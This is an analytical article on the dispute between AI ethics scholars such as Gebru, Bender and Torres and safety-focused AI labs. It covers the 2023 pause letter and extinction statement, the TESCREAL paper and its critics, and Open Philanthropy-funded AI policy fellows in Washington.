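# AI ethics scholars' critique of how safety-focused AI labs shape policy

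## Who the critics are and how the dispute began

Since 2023 a group of scholars has argued that some AI companies use their reputation for caution as a political tool. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. The group criticises the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the foundations and nonprofits close to them. The critics say these organisations use warnings of human extinction to steer AI policy towards their own interests. Their opponents reply that the danger is real, and that people can worry about it without ignoring the damage AI already does.

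### Two research traditions

The dispute follows a split between two traditions in AI research that existed before ChatGPT brought either one wide attention. AI ethics researchers study the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and concentrated power. AI safety researchers try to stop AI systems from causing accidents or catastrophes, including a loss of human control. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who built it, whose data it used and who is harmed.

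*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field a technical programme. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, has heavily influenced the field and funded much of it. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics.

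AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove false matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They then mapped co-authorship among the people with at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. Only 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

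The gap is real, but the headline number overstates how clean it is. The study labeled 51% of the authors in the network "mixed", and a single keyword from the other list was enough for that label. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the dispute. Co-authorship also doesn't reliably show who reads whose work.

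Roytburg and Miller attribute the distance between the two sides to two complaints. The ethics side makes the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from harms AI is causing now. Engineers complain that they can't tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model.

### The critics and their paper

Gebru became known in AI ethics for *Gender Shades* (2018), a study with Joy Buolamwini of how accurately commercial software classified the gender of faces. The software was least accurate on darker-skinned women. She later worked at Google, which, according to ForkLog, fired her after she criticised large language models in her research. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research at Google and later became chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models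 for download. Bender, at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller had argued that a program trained only on text has no access to what the text means. Torres studies the history and philosophy of existential risk, and is more concerned with the beliefs of the people who build AI than with how language models work.

Most of the later quarrel goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Mitchell co-wrote it under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The largest model the paper listed, Google's Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3.

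"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is largely about harm. Training takes a great deal of energy, and Bender and colleagues pointed out that people in the Maldives or Sudan, who bear the worst of climate change, get no comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Web text also overrepresents some groups. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Attempts to clean the data can make this worse. One widely used filter threw out any page containing a word from a list of about 400, mostly to do with sex, and so removed some of what gay and transgender people had written about themselves. Models trained on such text pick up its stereotypes. Bender and colleagues also expected extremists to use fluent machine text for recruitment, and they retold the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli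 police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Their remedies were mostly about planning. They wanted developers to budget for documenting their data, collect no more than they could document, and consider who might get hurt before they started building.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its definition of a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, with no reference to meaning. The paper gave two reasons to deny that such systems understand anything. First, experiments had shown that models that did well on comprehension tests were exploiting spurious cues, and they stopped doing well when researchers removed the cues. Second, Bender and Koller had argued on theoretical grounds that the training data contains only form and no meaning. The paper warned that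 researchers who chased high scores with ever larger models might have been "led down the garden path" and wasted their effort.

That warning has not held up. By 2026 language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Leaked cues in a test cannot explain a new proof. One can still hold the narrower theoretical point that a machine which proves a theorem means nothing by it. But that point no longer sets a limit on what the machine can do, so it does not justify dismissing a warning about powerful AI as hype. The paper's evidence on training data, bias and energy does not depend on the theoretical point.

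### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Its opening sentence was about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and a footnote to that sentence listed twelve works in alphabetical order, starting with *Stochastic Parrots*.

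Gebru objected that the institute had reversed the paper's meaning. In a post that ForkLog quotes, she wrote that one of the paper's main points was that claiming "human-competitive intelligence" for these models is itself one of their biggest harms. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that to cite someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This is an odd defence, because Gebru was objecting to that sentence.

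On 31 March the four authors replied together through DAIR. They agreed with several of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and noted that they had proposed such measures themselves in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* also quotes them as agreeing that "it is indeed time to act". But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good recommendations. They called the institute longtermist, after the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and tied it to a vision of posthumans colonising space. Their more practical complaint was that writing about "digital minds" that nobody can control lets the companies escape blame. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they insisted that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

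The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls instead for regulation to promote transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the harms the critics had in mind: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media polluting the supply of information, and power collecting in a few hands. The critics described the race to build bigger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which other decisions could undo.

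Both sides wanted the companies to stop racing towards larger models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had urged this two years before the institute did. Roytburg and Miller list support for the 2023 moratorium as common ground between ethics and safety, but this overstates their agreement, given how the paper's authors responded to the proposal. The two sides disagreed about why the companies should stop and who should get to make that case.

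In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres criticized the people behind the letter, arguing that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, as humanity's saviour. By Torres's account, billionaires believed this, companies began to build AGI, and then the same people became alarmed by the speed. Torres also complained that the letter left out what companies like OpenAI had already done, and pointed to reports of poverty-level wages for the Kenyan contractors who read graphic material to improve ChatGPT.

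Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and put forward priorities and a story about AI that served the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In the remarks Reuters printed, she did not say how the supporters benefited. Reuters itself reported that Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". PC Gamer put the foundation's 2021 gift at €3,531,696 and called it the largest listed donor. In the same year, though, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million, more than a hundred times as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Buterin as the organisation's largest donor by far, credits Musk with early seed money, and rules out donations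 from any company trying to build AGI, including Musk's. Musk signed the letter and now has an AI company, so the suspicion that he wanted to slow down his rivals had some basis. Tegmark called the suspicion "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The funding record does not show that the institute acts on Musk's behalf.

The Future of Life Institute also answered the charge of distraction. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers as harms from AI of any capacity, and named present-day measures the institute had supported, including the EU's AI Act. Its staff wrote that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". In response to the charge of hype, they conceded that they might be wrong about AGI, but thought the consequences too large to ignore if they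 were right. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work was in the same footnote, fitted neither camp. She had argued that existing AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, and told Reuters that it need not reach human level to do so.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Goudarzi (2023) reported Bender's reply in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bender said that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and a polluted information supply. Goudarzi asked why the technology's makers keep releasing it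 if it frightens them so much.

The question applies more strongly to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction, than to the March pause letter, which asked the labs to give something up. The statement did not call for a pause, a regulator or a law, so a chief executive could sign it and keep training models. But this is not evidence that the fear was invented. Amodei was publishing on AI accidents in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Many signatories had no AI product to sell, including the climate writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the statement's press release.

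### *The AI Con*

Bender developed her side of the argument in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research. "The AI project has always been more fantasy than reality," they write (quoted in Publishers Weekly). They divide AI enthusiasts into boosters, who promise that it will bring utopia, and doomers, who warn that it will kill everyone. In their view, both groups assume the technology is enormously powerful, and both distract from what Scroll.in's review calls its "concrete effects" on work, stereotypes and the environment. Bender and Hanna argue that if doomers really cared about the future of humanity, they would be working as hard as they could to cut carbon emissions, but instead there is a rush to build larger models that use more energy (quoted in the design magazine Eye).

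The criticism about energy applies to a lab that warns of doom while building AI, but not to the people who asked the labs to stop. The larger argument depends on how capable the models are, because boosters and doomers can share a premise that is true. In 2021 it was reasonable to think that both were exaggerating the abilities of a text predictor. That view is much harder to maintain after what models did in 2026, although a powerful technology can still attract hype, and talk about its future can still crowd out talk about its present.

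### Four separate claims

The dispute began as an argument over a footnote and has become a broad condemnation of how safety-focused AI labs shape policy. Its claims can be true or false independently of one another.

One claim is that an ideology drives the labs. The authors hinted at this when they called the institute longtermist, and Gebru and Torres made it the subject of their TESCREAL paper the following year. To support the claim, the critics need to show not only that people in the labs hold certain ideas, but also that those ideas explain the labs' behaviour better than commercial motives do, yet the authors' own statement had attributed the race to the profit motive.

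Critics claim that wealthy donors have used their money to place people who share those beliefs near government. Records of grants, salaries and jobs can largely settle whether this is true, whatever one thinks of the beliefs.

The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from other subjects, so assessing it requires a comparison with the attention those subjects would otherwise have received. A person who is entirely sincere about extinction can still have this effect. The Future of Life Institute may be right that nobody has to choose between present and future harms, but newspapers and legislatures may still focus on one at the expense of the other.

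The last charge is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Gebru was still making this charge in 2026. Because it concerns results, supporting it requires an actual rule and an account of who gains from it. The pause letter is a poor example because the labs themselves would have had to stop, and the extinction statement proposed no rule.

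## The TESCREAL paper and the replies to it

In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published their full case that an ideology drives the labs, in a paper in the journal *First Monday*. They try to explain why anyone wants to build AGI, and trace the ambition to seven overlapping ideologies and those ideologies to eugenics, the movement to breed a better human stock. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR web page that introduces the paper, they attribute the values behind "much of this goal" to this tradition, which leaves room for other motives.

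*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists Gebru and Torres's sources as the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on projects and money, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism. They also drew on their own experience. Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Gebru had disliked effective altruism since she first heard of it, and by 2023 she felt that its adherents were "preventing me from doing my job", as she told Torres in a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The two started using the acronym so that they wouldn't have to keep listing every affiliation of every person they mentioned.

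### The seven ideologies

The definitions below mostly follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide keyed to the paper.

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in its politics, which expected intelligence and lifespan to grow without limit.
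- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will soon surpass people and change the world faster than they can understand.
- Cosmism, in its modern form: posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalism: a community around the blog LessWrong whose members train themselves to reason better, and many of whom came to regard AI as the most important problem.
- Effective altruism: doing the most good by calculation, at first against global poverty and later through work on AI.
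- Longtermism: the long-term future matters so much because it could contain far more people than the present.

Torres described transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as its "galaxy brain", which combines the other themes into one account of what the future should be.

### What ties them together

The first tie to eugenics is historical descent. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for a programme of getting the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a template. The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call this early movement the first wave of eugenics. Supporters of the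 second wave hoped to use genetic engineering to change people within a single generation, and they spoke of individual choice, whereas Galton's followers had tried to control populations. Defenders call this "liberal eugenics", but Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. Torres found 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120. These ugly examples are evidence about the people involved, but they don't show how common such views are among the many others to whom Gebru and Torres apply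 the label.

The remaining ties between the groups are personal and, in a loose sense, religious. The same people are active in several of the groups, attend the same conferences and fund one another. They also expect either paradise or doom. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, promised an end to illness, and Sam Altman of OpenAI foresaw "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". Others expect AGI to kill everyone if its makers get its goals wrong. Gebru and Torres call these visions "two sides of the same coin" because some people who warn of doom still think the possible benefits justify building AGI.

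### Nick Bostrom's seven connections

Torres illustrates the bundle with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and anticipates the singularity. Torres describes him as a close colleague of Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had close ties to the rationalists and shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was also a founder of longtermism.

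Bostrom connects all seven ideologies, and his ideas reached the labs. Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel both took his 2014 book *Superintelligence* seriously, and both helped to fund OpenAI in 2015.

But Torres chose Bostrom because he has ties to all seven groups, which makes him unusual and a poor guide to what an ordinary effective altruist or rationalist believes. To find out whether the groups form one movement, a researcher would have to survey the members of each group and count how many accept the other six doctrines. Jaiswal's list of the paper's methods includes no such survey.

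### From the ideologies to the labs

Gebru and Torres then trace the people and money behind artificial general intelligence research. The term "artificial general intelligence" spread through a 2007 book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis approached Thiel for money after a conference called the Singularity Summit. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of existential risk research, also invested. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist foundation, later added $30 million. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

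The paper's best evidence concerns how the labs were founded. Gebru recalls that many AI researchers laughed at talk of superintelligence when DeepMind began. Ordinary investors had little reason to fund work on it at the time. The beliefs of the founders and their backers explain much of why these labs exist.

The TESCREAL ideologies explain much less about why the race to build AGI continues. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2023 Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reached a reported $10 billion, more than three hundred times Open Philanthropy's grant. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the ideologies a central reason why OpenAI and DeepMind pursue AGI, and in the same sentence described OpenAI as "funded primarily by Microsoft". Microsoft can want a share of OpenAI's profits without believing in posthumans. Gebru answers that the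 ideology and the business suit each other, because a billionaire who believes he is saving humanity need not give away his fortune or worry about how he treats his workers. That is plausible, but if she is right, the two motives are very hard to tell apart.

Some of the links are also weak. Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI, Musk's AI company. Globaia's list of funding recipients puts that money under xAI.

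### Systems with no defined job

Gebru and Torres also make an argument about engineering that does not depend on the history. Engineers normally specify what a product is for and the conditions under which it must work, then test that it does. AGI has no such specification. OpenAI's charter defines it by "economically valuable work", while Pennachin and Goertzel's definition includes a program's own "worries" and "feelings". Gebru and Torres argue that if a system is supposed to be able to do anything, nobody can design tests to determine what people should and should not use it for. They therefore consider a "safe AGI" a contradiction.

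Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had prompted it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

The argument shows that nobody can certify a general system for every use, but people can still test one for particular faults. A lab doesn't need to list everything a model might do before checking whether it will help someone make a weapon. Galactica's users had no specification either, and they found serious faults within days. Part of the argument is still important, because tests of this kind miss dangers that no tester thought of, and a system with more uses has more of these dangers.

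Gebru and Torres add that building general-purpose AI harms people, many of them outside the companies that build it. They argue that developers are less likely to know what their data contains when datasets are very large. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models did badly in those languages.

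Gebru and Torres's most important argument for policy is that talk of safety first attracts money to AGI, on the grounds that responsible people must build it, and then diverts scrutiny from present harms to a hypothetical apocalypse. They say this talk lets companies "describe themselves as 'AI safety' organizations" while releasing unsafe products and centralising power. Gebru and Torres quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, replied that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They contrast such remarks with the pay of OpenAI's Kenyan contractors, which was as low as $1.32 an hour.

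Tegmark's remark does rank the two kinds of harm, and rather brutally. But he runs a nonprofit that asked the labs to stop, so the remark can't show how a lab escapes blame. To show that, Gebru and Torres would need a case in which a regulator, court or legislature went easier on a company because it had warned of extinction. The cases that Jaiswal and Globaia recount from the paper involve harms that a company might want to hide, but they don't show that safety talk hid them.

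The TESCREAL paper proposes that researchers stop trying to build a machine for everything and instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", such as one that detects a crop disease or translates a particular language. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that ordinary regulators could address much of the problem with existing companies by making them prove that they had not taken their training data without consent, and by making it harder to exploit workers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) supports a similar change of direction on the simpler ground that researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so it cannot give them a common goal. That argument does not depend on any claim about eugenics. A ban on unscoped systems would sacrifice more now than in 2024, because general models can now do valuable work in mathematics and software.

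### How good is the family tree?

The connection between transhumanism and eugenics is solid, since Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name and led Britain's Eugenics Society. The connection to eugenics is weaker for the later movements in the acronym. Effective altruism formed in Oxford around global poverty, and is linked to Huxley mostly through people who were also transhumanists.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) gave transhumanism a more flattering origin than Gebru and Torres do. He began with the wish to acquire new capacities, which he considered as old as the species, and looked for early signs of it in burial rites and religious writing. Bostrom has an obvious interest in starting there, but both histories can be partly true. If they are, the TESCREAL bundle has more than one origin.

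The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that TESCREAL is a "highly polemical" concept and that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied in 2026 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the complaint about tone but not the more serious one about history. Gebru's own account partly supports Lazar. She told Truthdig's audience that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern deep learning, had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and that their field merged with it only after DeepMind and OpenAI appeared. The technology that made the AGI race possible therefore came largely from people with other motives.

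### Shared dreams and opposite policies

Gebru and Torres know that some of the people in the bundle want to speed AI up and others want to stop it. Torres divides them into accelerationists and "doomers", two groups that want the same future in space and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. In Truthdig, Torres wrote that the doomers began to worry about the plan for that future as AGI came closer.

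In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, written for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts much of this. Brennan compares the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI costs lives, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause it indefinitely. Both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will largely decide the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should vote. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who takes part in the conversation as a believer in all of its ideas. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Gebru and Torres encourage this mistake by calling a person a "TESCREAList" for endorsing any or all of the seven ideologies.

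Oliver Habryka of LessWrong put it more bluntly: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." This is only one person's experience, but cosmism has the weakest case for inclusion in the bundle. It matters to the history of AGI because Goertzel helped popularise the term "AGI", but much less to what people in the movement believe today. Even transhumanists vary in their views. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, Sirius suspected that many transhumanist-minded readers would find the wilder projections fantastical.

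James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh went further and called the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argued that it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another, and they were still contesting the acronym in late 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. The "conspiracy theory" label is unfair, because Gebru and Torres work from published books and reported investments and acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not share these worldviews. The point about contradictions is better. The Extropians wanted free markets rather than governments to steer the future, whereas Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, now supports a treaty that would permit military strikes to stop AI development.

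No government can do what both Andreessen and Yudkowsky want, so for an argument about policy, their disagreement matters more than a shared dream of colonising space. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, overlooks this difference. It describes most of the bundle's proponents as sharing a fantasy of creating superintelligence, and mentions only calls for a temporary stop. This fits Musk, who founded xAI three months after signing the pause letter, but not Yudkowsky. The grouping does not predict who favours which policy either. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on this than Andreessen is.

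### Origins and policies

Tracing a policy's intellectual origins, however accurately, does not refute it, because a careful proposal can share its origins with a slogan and still be a good one. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres and traces their talk of millenarianism to early twentieth-century disputes about determinism and Christian postmillennialism. If a view's origins could discredit it, these would count against Gebru and Torres's view too.

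An idea's origin can still suggest where to look for bias. *Whose Safety?* uses origins this way, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" in these visions of the future does not include Black and marginalised people. Researchers can check that claim, for instance by examining whose injuries safety tests measure, and what they find would count for or against a policy regardless of what Galton believed.

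Torres's better argument is about where the ideas lead. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, an act that raised the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. By comparison, almost any present sacrifice looks small. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres points out that Bostrom kept pre-emptive aggression as an option in 2002 and in 2019 suggested seriously considering a highly invasive system of global surveillance. Anyone can object to these proposals without tracing the history of the ideas behind them.

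Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on such calculations. Longtermist philosophers mostly treat tiny chances of vast rewards as a paradox to solve, and large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Those who worry about AI generally think the danger is near and fairly likely. Some leading figures in the bundle put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16% or more. If that catastrophe were extinction, a 16% chance would mean about 1.3 billion expected deaths among the eight billion people now living, so the risk would be worth taking seriously even without counting future people.

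But Brennan goes too far in concluding that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the same calculation would give 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone who was not a longtermist would put many present problems first. How much the ideology matters therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the history of eugenics cannot establish.

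## Foundation-funded advisers in Washington and the charge of distraction

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into the funding of AI policy advisers, headlined *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Until then critics had mostly argued about what people near the labs believed. Politico found that Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation that had helped fund OpenAI, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

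### Who paid whom

A 1970 law lets American nonprofits pay people who work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said it had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon gives experts in AI or biotechnology about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works, and then they look for a host. If a fellow and an office suit each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) and said most fellows' base salary was $105,000.

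Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

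Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that Congress consults. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. That September, Matheny joined Anthropic's new five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust.

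The foundation also had closer ties to the labs. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. Sam Altman of OpenAI had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

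### The critics and the replies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concern with speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and expected licensing to entrench the biggest companies because few others could meet the conditions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest.

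Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, whatever their own beliefs. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns away donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. He also said he had found some fellows from the big AI companies quite critical of their former employers. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing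 or placing fellows and that nobody involved was motivated by money. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with a document Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, the foundation described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Both statements can be sincere. A programme can lean one way without screening anyone, because a funder known for worrying about catastrophe will attract applicants who share the worry. Neither side offered a survey of Horizon's fellows, which would show how far they lean.

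The supporters' best argument is that Congress needed the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, notes that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Zwetsloot wants Congress to have permanent in-house experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower its staff, and hopes that programmes like his will become unnecessary. This answers the complaint that Horizon exists at all, but not Stretton's complaint about a conflict of interest, which a shortage of experts doesn't remove.

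### Did the network control the agenda?

Politico documented the funding and the placements thoroughly. Its headline claim that the network "took over Washington" is an inference, and details in the article limit it. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy, according to his office. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mostly worked on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any bill on present harms that a fellow stopped.

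The best evidence of an attempt to steer policy involves RAND rather than Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said the draft was not final and denied that any funder could influence RAND's conclusions. That September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

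People in the network sought licensing, and at least one senator found their warnings persuasive, but this does not show that licensing would have served the labs. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden only rich companies and so help start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. That holds for start-ups that stay small, but Raji is right about those that want to compete with OpenAI. The labs also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

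The story grew as others repeated it. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The word "covertly" fits Alstott's email but poorly describes the fellowship, since Politico had found the fellows' biographies on Horizon's website.

### The funder and the fellowship since 2023

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its December newsletter, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name better suited a funder that works with many donors. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to oversee its work on American AI policy, which Muehlhauser had run. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that tries to speed up scientific and industrial progress and that the foundation had backed early on. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing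 Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he described one task of philanthropy as getting "thoughtful people in the room to debate the tradeoffs". He was candidly describing what the critics object to, although his career suggests that the people brought into these debates will not all be "doomers".

The Horizon Fellowship also continues to place fellows in Congress, the executive branch and Washington think tanks. It took applications until 30 August 2026 for fellows who will start in 2027.

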